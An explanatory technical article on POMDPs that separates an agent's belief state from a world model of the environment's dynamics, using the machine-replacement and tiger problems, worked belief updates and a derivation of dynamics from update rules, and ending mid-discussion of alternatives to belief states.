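# Belief states versus world models in claims about what agents must learn

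## Two kinds of knowledge: where things stand and how they change

A belief state is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible current conditions of an environment it cannot fully see. A world model, in the main sense used here, is information about how the environment would respond to each action and what the agent would then observe. Both ideas come from the theory of decision making under uncertainty. Operations researchers had worked out much of that theory by the 1970s, and AI researchers took it up in the 1990s.

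It is a theorem that an agent with the right belief state has all the information about its situation that it needs to act optimally. Other theorems show that an observer can recover how an environment works from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. People cite both kinds of result when they argue over whether a trained AI system "has a world model." They often treat a proof that an agent must keep track of its situation as a proof that it knows how its surroundings work, which is a different conclusion and needs different evidence.

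### A machine with an unseen fault

Smallwood and Sondik (1973) illustrated the theory with a machine-maintenance problem. *Machine Replacement*, an online description of a problem of this kind, gives numbers for a machine with two internal parts, either of which can break without anyone noticing. In each production cycle, every working part has a 10% chance of breaking, and each broken part then has a 50% chance of making the product defective. Before a cycle, the operator can run the machine and ignore the product, run it and examine the product, stop the line to inspect the machine and replace any broken parts, or stop the line and replace both parts without inspecting them. A good product earns 1. Examining the product costs 0.25, stopping to inspect costs 0.5 plus 1 for each broken part, and replacing both parts without inspection costs 2.

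A problem of this kind is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives an account of POMDPs that AI researchers still cite. The environment is always in some hidden state, which the agent does not see directly. For the machine, the state is the number of broken parts, which is zero, one or two. The agent (the operator) picks an action, the state may change, and the agent receives an observation and a reward.

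The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. If both parts of the machine work and the operator runs a cycle, the machine ends with no broken parts 81% of the time, one 18% of the time and two 1% of the time. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action, so a machine with one broken part behaves the same however long ago the part broke.

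The dynamics consist of T and the observation probability O(o | s′, a), which is the chance of seeing o once action a has led to state s′. An operator who examines the product finds a defect with probability 0 if both parts work, 0.5 if one is broken and 0.75 if both are, assuming that the two parts spoil the product independently. An operator who ignores the product learns nothing from it. Some authors let the observation depend on the state alone, but in the machine example it must also depend on the action, because examining a product changes what the operator finds out without affecting the parts.

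The agent's history is the sequence of its actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from that history. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the history and the task to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy may be partly random. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation would do badly. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, which would have to do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike.

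### The belief and its update

Histories grow without limit. The belief state lets an agent stop carrying them around, because once it has the right probabilities for the current state, no further detail about the past would improve them. After taking action a and observing o, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new belief b′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

This rule applies Bayes' theorem once per step and is easiest to read from right to left. The term b(s) is the probability that the agent gave to state s before acting. Multiplying it by T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and summing over s gives the probability that the agent is now in s′, before it takes the observation into account. The agent then multiplies this sum by O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o if the action led to s′. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent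 divides each result by the total to make the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the operator starts with a new machine, so her belief over zero, one and two broken parts is (1, 0, 0). She runs a cycle, and the transition step turns her belief into (0.81, 0.18, 0.01). She then examines the product and finds it good. A good product has probability 1 if both parts work, 0.5 if one is broken and 0.25 if two are, so the weighted numbers are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.0025. Dividing by their sum, 0.9025, gives a new belief of about (0.90, 0.10, 0.003). If the product had been defective, the weighted numbers would have been 0, 0.09 and 0.0075, and she would now be certain of a fault and 92% sure that only one part was broken.

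The same good product can support quite different beliefs. If she had examined only the tenth product and found it good, she would have been about 27% sure that both parts still worked.

An agent's belief can change even when its observation stays the same. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third, where the other three cells look identical. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to the three non-goal cells. After one step east with no goal in sight, its belief should be (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450), and after a second it should be (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent saw the same thing both times, but applying the transition table twice shifted probability towards the eastern end.

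Keeping only the most likely state is not enough. An operator who thinks a fault is 10% likely and one who thinks it is 40% likely would both write down "no fault", but they should not be equally willing to pay 0.25 for an examination. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about a lost robot, whose best move may be to ask for directions because it is lost.

The belief is a list of numbers about the machine's current state, and it changes at every step. T and O apply to the machine at any time and do not change. The belief has three entries, while T has 36 (four actions × three starting states × three end states) and O has 24.

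### Two questions

A belief describes which state an agent is probably in. Predicting what would happen if the agent took a particular action requires knowledge of the dynamics. An agent can in principle be good at tracking its state and poor at predicting the effects of its actions, or the reverse.

The operator could have her current belief written on a clipboard, and T and O in full in a manual from the manufacturer. The clipboard has no information about what blind replacement would do, and the manual has none about whether a part is broken today. With both, she could work out the probable result of any action from her current situation. With the manual and a complete log of past cycles, she could work out the belief on the clipboard herself, but she could not work out T and O from the clipboard alone.

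Engineers have long treated these as separate problems. Zhu sorts the classical literature by whether the state is visible and whether the dynamics are known. Filtering infers a hidden state when the dynamics are known, and the Kalman filter is its best-known solution. System identification estimates unknown dynamics from recorded behaviour. Kaelbling and colleagues work on the filtering side, looking for the best way to behave "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and a reward structure. Their robot has a map of the corridors but can still get lost.

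In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) point out that the belief update presupposes the transition function T, the observation function O and a starting distribution, and they study a setting where the agent has none of these. Their system has a language model write candidate dynamics as code. It runs the belief update under each candidate, scores the candidate by how well the resulting beliefs account for the recorded observations, and sends the failures back for revision. The system has to find the dynamics, and it computes the beliefs from them.

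That order of work also makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that any agent with correct beliefs must know T and O, since both appear in the update formula. An agent that runs the formula does need them. But the formula specifies only what the belief should be, not how an agent must compute it, and a trained network may produce the right probabilities, or the right actions, another way. Each update also uses only the part of T that belongs to the action taken. The operator could update her belief correctly for a year of production without using the entries for blind replacement.

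The distinction between belief states and world models is less clear when the agent does not know which dynamics apply. Suppose an operator does not know whether her machine is a brand whose parts break 10% of the time or one whose parts break 30% of the time. If she treats the brand as part of the hidden state, her belief carries information about the dynamics, since it gives a probability to each breakdown rate. Zhu's framework covers this case by including an environment that stays fixed during an episode and that the agent may have to identify from its history. This is why the history can be useful even to an agent that sees the physical state perfectly. The belief still only assigns odds between the brands, though, and the enlarged transition table specifies how each brand behaves.

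### What people mean by "world model"

The phrase "world model" has no settled meaning. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey more than 400 works and find that reinforcement learning researchers use it for learned transitions, computer vision researchers for video and 3D generators, and language-agent researchers for simulation in text. *WorldFoundry* (2026) calls the lack of a precise shared definition a basic obstacle to the field.

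Some researchers use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) deliberately define it this way in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They say a network contains a world model if some simple function, for example a linear one, maps its internal activity to a simplified picture of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The picture must not already be easy to read from the input data. They do not require the network to be able to simulate the results of actions, and leave that to later work.

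Others use "world model" to mean a one-step transition model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explicitly distinguish this sense from the representation of state, and say they follow reinforcement learning usage. They define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities with error within a stated bound. One-step predictions are enough because, in a Markov environment, an agent can chain them to predict the outcome of any policy. The definition has no observation probabilities because their environments are fully observed.

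A third usage centres on predicting what the agent will see. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) did much to popularise the phrase. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a large network, without rewards, to compress what an agent sees and predict what comes next, and then trained a small controller on top of it. Today's video generators are called world models for a similar reason, although many of them take no actions as input. A system that fits one usage need not fit another. Li and colleagues remark that, under their definition, the systems Ha and Schmidhuber called world models need not contain a world model.

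Broader definitions cover both kinds of knowledge. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) reports that researchers typically define a world model by three distributions, for transitions, observations and rewards, and objects that many tasks fit the formulas without serving the purpose of a world model. Zhu accepts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's "structure, state, or dynamics". Because of the "or", a belief state alone counts as a world model under this definition.

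In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) proposes the strictest recent definition. The team reserves the term for systems that maintain an internal representation of state, model how that state changes over time and, where relevant, under intervention, and generate testable predictions. A belief state alone does not meet the second requirement. The team also warns that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be useless for control if it loses track of hidden state or gets the effects of actions wrong.

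From here on, "world model" means information from which the dynamics can be computed, including for actions the agent would not take. That information may be in an explicit module or spread through a network's weights, and the agent need not use it to plan. The requirement to cover untaken actions is the demanding part. An operator who always examines and never replaces could know all the consequences of examining, but if she does not know what replacing would do, she has only part of a world model.

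### What "model-free" leaves open

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, model-based methods use an explicit predictor of the environment, either supplied or learned, to plan or to improve the policy. Model-free methods have no such predictor and instead train the policy directly from experience, or train estimates of how much reward each action will bring. These labels describe how the agent was built, and an agent built without a predictor may still have learned the relevant information about its environment because it helped to earn reward.

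There is some evidence that this happens. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wijmans and others, who found map-like representations inside navigation agents trained without a model. But such a map is mainly evidence about tracking. It comes close to describing dynamics where it records walls, since walls determine which moves are possible, but it doesn't show what happens when the agent pushes a door it has always walked past. As Li and colleagues note, we know where the model is in a model-based agent because the designers put it there. In a model-free agent, researchers have to look for one by examining the agent's internals or behavior.

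## Constructed cases: tracking without dynamics, and when tracking reveals them

It is hard to find out what a large trained network has learned, but in an environment with two or three hidden states, anyone can calculate the correct beliefs and the best policy, then change the dynamics slightly and see what else changes. In some of these environments, an agent can track its situation perfectly with a memory that holds no transition probabilities. In others, a program has a perfect model of the environment but no information about its current state. Similar calculations also support the best argument on the other side, that a rule for updating beliefs exactly has the dynamics built into it.

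### When the agent sees everything

If the machine with two breakable parts had a reliable gauge showing how many parts are broken, the operator's correct belief would always give probability 1 to the number on the gauge, and she would not need Bayes' theorem to find it. Kaelbling and colleagues begin with environments of this kind, which they call Markov decision processes (MDPs), before they turn to hidden states. In POMDP terms, the table of observation probabilities is an identity matrix, and *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that the POMDP then simplifies to an MDP.

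Suppose the gauge reads 1. The operator's belief is (0, 1, 0) whether parts break 10% or 30% of the time. Her tracking is perfect in both cases, but nobody could learn the breakdown rate from her belief.

Someone with a full log of the gauge readings could estimate the rate quite easily. But an operator who keeps only her belief throws the log away, and the evidence about the dynamics goes with it. (The exception is the operator from the previous section who treats the machine's brand as part of the hidden state.)

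A good operator of a visible machine may still know a lot about breakdowns, because the breakdown rate affects whether it is worth replacing a single broken part. But that knowledge isn't in her belief state. We can't conclude that an agent has a world model just because its belief is accurate, since a gauge is enough to give it that belief.

### The tiger problem

The visible machine may seem like a cheat because it makes tracking trivial. Tracking isn't trivial in the tiger problem, which goes back to *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, and is probably the most common illustration of a POMDP.

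An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward gives 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and does not move the tiger. It then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side otherwise. After the agent opens a door, the tiger goes behind a random door and the game continues. The agent also hears a sound when it opens a door, but the sound is equally likely to come from either side, so it gives no information about where the tiger is. The calculations below use a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward one step later is worth 95% as much.

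The agent starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the tiger is on the left. Each sound from the left multiplies those odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other. If one side leads by one sound, the agent should be 85% sure the tiger is there. If it leads by two, the odds are 32.1 to 1 and the agent should be 97.0% sure.

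Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is simply to keep listening until you have heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door. They drew it as a graph in which the agent only has to remember its current node. Five nodes are enough, because the lead can be two or one on either side, or zero.

To find out what this policy is worth, let V₀, V₁ and V₂ be the expected discounted totals with a lead of zero, one and two:

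V₀ = −1 + 0.95 V₁

V₁ = −1 + 0.95 (0.745 V₂ + 0.255 V₀)

V₂ = 6.68 + 0.95 V₀

The 0.745 in the second line is the probability that the next sound agrees with the first (0.85² + 0.15²). The 6.68 in the third line is the average result of opening a door at a belief of 0.970, which is 10 × 0.970 − 100 × 0.030 calculated with unrounded probabilities. Solving the three equations gives V₀ ≈ 19.4, V₁ ≈ 21.4 and V₂ ≈ 25.1.

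The policy is optimal if no single change of action improves it. With a lead of two, opening is worth 25.1, while listening once more and then returning to the policy is worth 24.4. With a lead of one, listening is worth 21.4 and opening only 11.9. Opening is clearly better at any lead above two, and listening is much better than guessing when the belief is even.

The counter does not use the number 0.85. If the agent's hearing were 90% accurate, a lead of two would justify a belief of 0.988 instead of 0.970, but the same counter would still be optimal. At 80% accuracy, a lead of two would justify a belief of only 0.941, and the agent should wait for a third sound. The table gives the value of three counters, starting from an even belief.

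| Hearing accuracy | Belief at a lead of two | Open at a lead of one | Open at a lead of two | Open at a lead of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.941 | −127.2 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.970 | −73.6 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | −20.0 | 33.1 | 22.0 |

Repeating the comparison for other accuracies shows that opening at a lead of two is the best policy for any accuracy between about 0.834 and 0.960. An observer who sees the agent use this counter, and knows the rewards, the discount factor and that the agent acts optimally, can conclude that the accuracy is in that range.

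An observer who doesn't know the discount factor knows even less. Kaelbling and colleagues report that an agent with an accuracy of 0.65 needs a lead of five. That is the best lead if the discount factor is 0.75, but at 0.95 the agent is more patient and does slightly better by waiting for a lead of six.

The counter can be called a belief-equivalent state, because two histories since the last reset have the same count exactly when they justify the same belief. It therefore tracks the tiger as well as the belief does. But it stores no probabilities, and converting a count into a belief requires knowing the accuracy.

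### Does the counter refute the need for a model?

Six and colleagues open their paper by claiming that no agent can do well in its surroundings without learning an internal model of them. The counter seems to be a counterexample. A learner could try each of the three counters in the table for a few thousand games and keep the one that earned the most. At a hearing accuracy of 0.85, it would choose a lead of two. It would then act optimally and track perfectly without ever estimating how accurate its hearing was.

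The claim has a reasonable defence. Six and colleagues allow the model to be implicit, and a lead of two earning more than a lead of three is itself evidence that the accuracy is above 0.834. If a world model may be approximate, as Richens and colleagues allow for transitions, the choice of counter amounts to estimating the accuracy at 0.897, give or take 0.063. This can fairly be called a little knowledge of the dynamics, but it is far less than someone would infer from finding the belief 0.970 inside the agent.

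Good behaviour often requires only a rough estimate of the relevant parameter. In *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023), an algorithm learns an unknown hearing parameter while playing a version of the tiger game in which opening a door ends the game. In one run that the paper follows closely, the resulting policy was nearly or exactly optimal. A planner that estimates the parameter at 0.88 when the true value is 0.85 will choose the same counter as a planner that knows the true value.

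The tiger problem is also an easy case, because listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the transition step of the belief update changes nothing. In Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor, where the agent sees the same thing after both steps, the transition step accounts for the whole difference between the two beliefs, and an agent couldn't track its position without some counterpart to that step. The tiger problem therefore shows only that tracking does not always require the dynamics in a usable form.

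### Exact dynamics without a memory

A computer program that has the complete tables T and O for the tiger problem can answer any hypothetical question about it. If the tiger is on the left and the agent listens, the program gives an 85% chance of a sound from the left. If the agent opens a door, the program gives even odds for the tiger's next position. The program has a world model in the full sense, which covers even actions that a sensible agent would never take.

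But if the program keeps no record of what has happened, it can do no better than the starting probability of one half for the tiger's location. The office robot that Kaelbling and colleagues describe can get lost for the same reason, even though it has a map.

Giving the program the latest sound doesn't help much. If the agent has heard left, left, left and right, the lead is two, so it should be 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. A program that uses only the last sound would put that probability at 15% and favour the wrong door. Its belief in either door never exceeds 0.85, and opening a door at 0.85 loses 6.5 on average. Given those beliefs, its best plan is to listen forever, with a reward of −1 per step and a discounted total of −20. The counter's total is 19.4, and it doesn't need to know the accuracy.

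An experiment in *Belief-State Engine* (2026) comes close to this case. A language model chooses the actions, and a separate program computes the belief. Without the step that corrects the belief after each sound, the belief stayed at one half, so the language model got an identical prompt every turn. In 23 of 25 games it was still listening when time ran out. Removing the transition step made almost no difference, because listening doesn't move the tiger. A version in which the model kept its belief in ordinary language behaved exactly like a version with no belief at all.

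A simulator that predicts perfectly from any given starting point may still be a poor guide for an agent that doesn't know its starting point.

### How an exact belief update contains the dynamics

So far the argument has compared the dynamics with a belief, or with a memory that does the same job. Someone who thinks that tracking and dynamics go together could reply that this is the wrong comparison, because an agent that tracks its situation also has a rule for updating its belief, and that rule depends on T and O.

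*AI in a vat* (2025) goes further and counts beliefs as world models. If a machine with hidden states reproduces how an environment responds to actions, one can build a second machine that does the same and whose states are beliefs about the first machine's states. The second machine's current belief, the action and the observation together determine its next belief. Here the world model is the whole machine, including its update rule and output probabilities, not just the current belief.

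How much of the dynamics can one recover from the update rule alone? The answer below is worked out here from the update formula, and a published counterpart follows it. For each action a and observation o, combine the two tables into one matrix:

M_{a,o}(s′, s) = O(o | s′, a) T(s′ | s, a)

Each entry is the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′ and also produces observation o. To update a belief, the agent multiplies it by this matrix and divides the result by its total:

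b′ = M_{a,o} b / (sum of the entries of M_{a,o} b)

Suppose an observer doesn't know T or O but can find out the new belief that follows from any previous belief, action and observation.

The observer first finds each matrix up to a scale. Doubling every entry of a matrix doesn't change the new belief, because the division cancels the factor of two, so the observer can't learn the matrix's overall size from its updates. The observer can recover everything else about the matrix if its rank is at least two, which means that it doesn't send all beliefs to the same new belief.

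To see why, suppose two matrices M and N always produce the same new belief. Then Mb is a multiple of Nb for every belief b, but the multiple might depend on b. Take two beliefs b₁ and b₂ that N sends in different directions, with multiples κ₁ and κ₂. M sends their average to ½(κ₁Nb₁ + κ₂Nb₂), which must be a multiple of ½(Nb₁ + Nb₂). Since Nb₁ and Nb₂ point in different directions, κ₁ and κ₂ must be equal. If N sends two beliefs in the same direction, comparing each with a third belief that N sends elsewhere shows that their multiples are also equal. The multiple is therefore the same for all beliefs, and M is N times a constant.

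The observer then has to find the scales. The entries in column s of M_{a,o} add up to the probability of observing o after taking action a in state s. For each state, these probabilities must add up to 1 across observations, which gives one equation per state, with one unknown scale per observation. If the vectors of column sums for the different observations are linearly independent, only one set of scales solves the equations.

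Once the scales are known, summing the matrices M_{a,o} over all observations o gives T, because the probabilities O(o | s′, a) sum to 1 over o. Dividing an entry of M_{a,o} by the matching entry of T then gives O, wherever that entry of T isn't zero.

### The calculation for listening

The tiger problem has two hidden states, so each matrix has four entries. Starting from an even belief, the optimal agent listens only when its probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.15, 0.5 or 0.85. A sound from the left raises these probabilities to 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970.

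The calculation is simplest with odds. Write the unknown matrix for this sound as rows (w, x) and (y, z). If the old odds are r, the new odds are

r′ = (w r + x) / (y r + z)

The old odds of 3/17, 1 and 17/3 become 1, 17/3 and 289/9, respectively. This gives three equations for the ratios between w, x, y and z, and their only solution has x = 0, y = 0 and w/z = 17/3. The matrix for a sound from the left must therefore be a multiple of the diagonal matrix with entries 17 and 3. Similarly, the matrix for a sound from the right is a multiple of the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 17.

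The column sums are (17, 3) and (3, 17), which are linearly independent. If α and β are the two scales, then 17α + 3β = 1 and 3α + 17β = 1, so both scales are 1/20. The scaled matrices have (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85) on their diagonals. They add up to the identity matrix, which is the transition table for listening because listening doesn't move the tiger. The recovered hearing accuracy is 0.85, the correct value.

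An observer who saw the agent's numerical beliefs during a few games would therefore learn everything about listening, while one who saw just the counter's choices would learn only that the accuracy was between 0.834 and 0.960.

Opening a door is different. The optimal agent opens the right-hand door only when it assigns probability 0.970 to the tiger being on the left, and its belief then becomes one half. That single update is consistent with the real rule, which puts the tiger behind a random door, but also with a rule under which a tiger on the right always stays there and a tiger on the left stays with probability 0.516. To tell these rules apart, an observer would need to know how the agent updates from other beliefs. An agent that runs the full formula could provide those updates, but one that has only learned to reset its belief in the situations it meets could not.

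Six and colleagues found a similar gap in a real learning system. In their Block task, the agent sees only the stack of blocks in its current column and the block it is holding. Their system had to infer the dynamics from ten demonstrations, which left open what happens when the gripper reaches the edge of the row. Further play did not reliably fix the resulting mistake, and the system won 60% of the games. A competing system that could see the hidden states during learning won every game.

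### Published results on recovering a filter

Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems*, studied almost the same question, but their goal was to work out how good an opponent's sensors are by watching what the opponent does. They start from a sequence of beliefs from a Bayesian filter and try to reconstruct the transition table, the observation table and the observations. Their tracker doesn't affect the state it tracks, so their result corresponds to the calculation above for a single action.

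They assume that both tables have only positive entries and full column rank, which rules out any observation whose probabilities are a linear combination of those of other observations. Under these assumptions, they prove that two different pairs of tables can never give the same updates for all beliefs. They also prove that, for each observation, an observer needs only one more belief than there are states, provided the beliefs are spread out enough. For two states, any three different beliefs are enough, and the tiger agent listens at exactly three. Another of their theorems uses the same kind of normalisation to remove the unknown scales.

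Their observer also has a harder job than the one in the tiger calculation, because it doesn't know which observation caused each update. Their algorithm has to group the updates first, and it recovers the observations only up to relabelling. They tested it on a random walk over five states with three possible observations. It usually recovered both tables to within 0.001 from about 50 beliefs, although a rough theoretical estimate of the number needed was 375.

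In that test, two pairs of hidden states had identical observation probabilities, which would be a serious obstacle for someone who had only the observations. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) proves that if a class of POMDPs allows two hidden states with the same observation probabilities, no estimator is uniformly consistent, meaning none is guaranteed to converge on the true tables across the whole class. This holds even if longer sequences of observations distinguish the states. Beliefs are much more informative than observations because each one gives a probability for each named hidden state.

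The method recovers the tables that the tracker's filter uses, and these tables may be wrong. Mattila and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because the method can find an opponent's estimate of the dynamics even when that estimate is bad. For AI systems, this means that an agent with a consistent but inaccurate update has an inaccurate model of its world. The recovered dynamics are the true ones only if the updates are exactly right.

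Starting from actions is also much harder than starting from beliefs. To infer an opponent's beliefs from its actions, Mattila and colleagues assume that the observer knows the opponent's cost function, that the costs vary smoothly with the action, and that the opponent can choose from a continuous range of actions without constraints. They leave discrete actions for future work, because many beliefs may lead to the same action. The tiger agent has only three actions. Kaelbling and colleagues show that when two decisions remain and there is no discounting, an optimal agent listens whatever it believes, so an observer can't learn anything about its belief from that choice.

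### Updates that lose the dynamics

The derivation fails when a matrix has rank one, and the visible machine is the standard case. The matrix for running a cycle and then reading 1 on the gauge has only one nonzero row. With a 10% breakdown rate, that row is (0.18, 0.9, 0), the chances of ending up with one broken part after starting with zero, one or two. Whatever the old belief was, the new belief is (0, 1, 0). A 30% breakdown rate would change the numbers in the row but not the update, so the rate can't be recovered from the update rule.

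A tiny amount of noise changes this in principle. Suppose the gauge is right 99.8% of the time and shows each of the two wrong numbers 0.1% of the time. Every matrix then has full rank, and the derivation works, but the difference it relies on is small. If the operator starts with a new machine, runs a cycle and sees a 1, the probability that both parts still work is 0.0045 with a breakdown rate of 10% and 0.0012 with a rate of 30%. A researcher who reads approximate beliefs out of a trained network would probably miss this difference. Better sensors make it easier for an agent to track its environment but make its beliefs less informative about the dynamics.

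The transitions can sometimes be recovered even when the matrix has rank one. In the tiger problem, opening a door resets every belief to one half, whichever sound follows. An observer who knew this for all beliefs could conclude that the tiger's next position is random, because no other transition table fits. But the observer couldn't tell how often each of the meaningless sounds occurs.

The scales can also be ambiguous when the ranks are sufficient. Suppose the tiger is silent the same fraction of the time whichever door it is behind, and the other sounds are as reliable as before. Silence leaves the belief unchanged, and the other two updates stay the same. There are now three observations and only two states, so the column sums can't be linearly independent. The observer can still conclude that listening doesn't move the tiger, but can't tell whether silence is rare or common. An agent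 needs to know this to decide if the game is worth playing. If the tiger is silent half the time, the value of opening at a lead of two falls from 19.4 to 2.1, although the agent's updates are exactly right in both cases.

Recoded memories are a more important problem in practice, because there is no particular reason to expect trained agents to store probabilities. The counter adds one after a sound from the left and subtracts one after a sound from the right. This rule is the same for every accuracy, so an observer can't learn from it that the accuracy is 0.85. Converting a count of k into a belief requires the formula 0.85ᵏ / (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ), which contains the accuracy, but the agent doesn't store that formula. If a researcher fits a decoder from counts to beliefs using records of where the tiger really was, the decoder will contain the accuracy because those records supplied it.

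The counter is still somewhat informative. If an observer is told that it separates histories exactly as the belief does, then a sound from the left followed by one from the right must cancel out. They would not cancel if the tiger sometimes moved between sounds, because the later sound would then count for more. So the observer could infer that the tiger stays put and that hearing is equally good on both sides. But an observer who knows only that the agent's choices are optimal can't rule out that the tiger changes doors very rarely, because the same counter would still be optimal if the changes were rare enough.

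Networks do seem to keep memories that differ from the belief. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) describes agents with recurrent memories that learned tiger problems with hearing accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. The researchers mapped each agent's memory to the correct belief, and the belief to the memory. For an agent trained with RL², a standard method, on the 0.8 problem, the error was about 0.0003 from memory to belief and about 0.25 from belief to memory. The memory held enough to work out the belief almost perfectly, but it also varied in ways that the belief did not. To apply the derivation to such an agent, one would first have to choose how to translate memory states into probabilities, and the result would depend partly on that choice.

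## Theorems that beliefs are enough for optimal control

Many people expect to find beliefs inside agents that act well under uncertainty, mainly because a theorem from the 1960s shows that an agent that knows only its current belief can do as well as one that remembers its entire history. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied the problem for a finite number of hidden states, Smallwood and Sondik described the shape of the solution, and Kaelbling and colleagues presented both results to AI researchers. The theorem only concerns what an agent could use, and its proof shows who has to know the dynamics and when.

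### The proof

Suppose an agent has belief b after some history and is considering action a. To judge the action, it needs to know the expected immediate reward, the probability of each possible next observation, and the belief it would have after each one. All of these depend on the history only through b.

The expected reward is an average over the hidden states, where R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s:

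ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

The probability of observing o is

Pr(o | b, a) = Σₛ′ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The agent divides by this same total when it updates its belief. The update rule takes b, a and o and returns the new belief, τ(b, a, o). Because of the Markov property, the past can matter only by changing how likely each hidden state is.

With one decision left, the best the agent can do is to pick the action with the largest ρ(b, a), so nothing about the history matters beyond b. Now suppose this is also true with k − 1 decisions left, and let Vₖ₋₁(b) be the best achievable total. With k decisions left, the best total is

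Vₖ(b) = maxₐ [ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) Vₖ₋₁(τ(b, a, o))]

where γ is the discount factor. Nothing on the right refers to the history, so the claim holds for k decisions, then for k + 1, and so on. For an agent that never stops, a discount factor below 1 makes all the rewards after step k worth at most a constant times γᵏ, which shrinks to nothing as k grows.

An operator who has just replaced both parts of her machine has the same belief, (1, 0, 0), as an operator with a new machine. Their prospects are therefore the same, even if the repaired machine has a long record of defects.

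Kaelbling and colleagues describe the result as turning a POMDP into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. They admit that the new MDP's reward function, ρ, looks strange, because the agent seems to earn reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They say this does no harm because the beliefs come from a correct model, so they match the true probabilities. If the model is wrong, an agent can maximise ρ and still do badly.

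### Where the dynamics enter

The formula for Vₖ uses T and O twice, in the observation probabilities and in the belief update. Whoever solves the problem has to know T and O, but that need not be the agent.

In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik proved that with a finite number of decisions left, the best achievable total is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. There are only finitely many plans, each consisting of an action and, for each possible observation, a shorter plan to follow next. Each plan has an expected total in each hidden state. Its value at a belief is the average of those totals weighted by the belief's probabilities, so it is linear in the belief. The best achievable total at each belief is the maximum of these finitely many linear functions.

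In the tiger problem with two decisions left and no discounting, one plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door if the sound comes from the left, and listen again otherwise. If the tiger is on the left, this plan is worth −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35. If the tiger is on the right, it is worth −16.85. Listening twice is worth −2 either way, so the plan is better than listening twice when the agent is more than 61% sure that the tiger is on the left. Above 98%, listening and then opening the right-hand door regardless of the sound is better still.

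The designer needs the hearing accuracy of 0.85 to calculate these values. Once they are in a table, an agent with the right belief can choose the best plan without consulting T or O. The table still contains some information about the dynamics. Someone who knew the rewards could recover the accuracy from the value 7.35, since 11p − 2 = 7.35 only if p = 0.85.

The designer can remove that information too by converting the solution into a graph like the one Kaelbling and colleagues drew for the tiger counter. In some POMDPs, though, the best policy has no finite description, so a finite graph can only approximate it. When the conversion succeeds, the designer has used the dynamics to build the agent, but the finished agent has neither the dynamics nor a numerical belief.

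An agent that runs the update formula itself does need the dynamics. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) built a system for when the dynamics are not known in advance. It learns a simplified model of the environment, with access to the true hidden states during training. The system uses this model to train a network that approximates the belief update, and trains a policy on the network's output. After training, the policy no longer needs access to the hidden states.

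This agent has learned a lot about its environment's dynamics, because its designers built it to. But Avalos and colleagues minimise the model's errors on the histories that the agent's own policy tends to produce, so a small error doesn't guarantee good predictions for actions that the policy avoids.

### From "beliefs suffice" to "agents learn world models"

The theorem shows that an optimal policy can be written in terms of beliefs. People who cite it as evidence that capable agents have world models usually infer that an optimal agent must use beliefs, and from there that it must know the dynamics. The theorem alone supports neither inference.

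Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, objects to the step from showing that agents can act optimally using beliefs to concluding that they must use them. The classical results are constructive, meaning that they give one way to act optimally and leave open whether there are others. Storing the whole history is also enough for optimal control, but this doesn't show that capable agents must have perfect recall.

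There are also much smaller alternatives. Aditya Mahajan, a control theorist, sets one as an exercise in the *Introduction* chapter of his online course notes. An agent can run a machine that wears out over time, or stop to inspect it and then choose whether to repair or replace it. It is enough for the agent to remember the machine's condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement and the number of steps since then.

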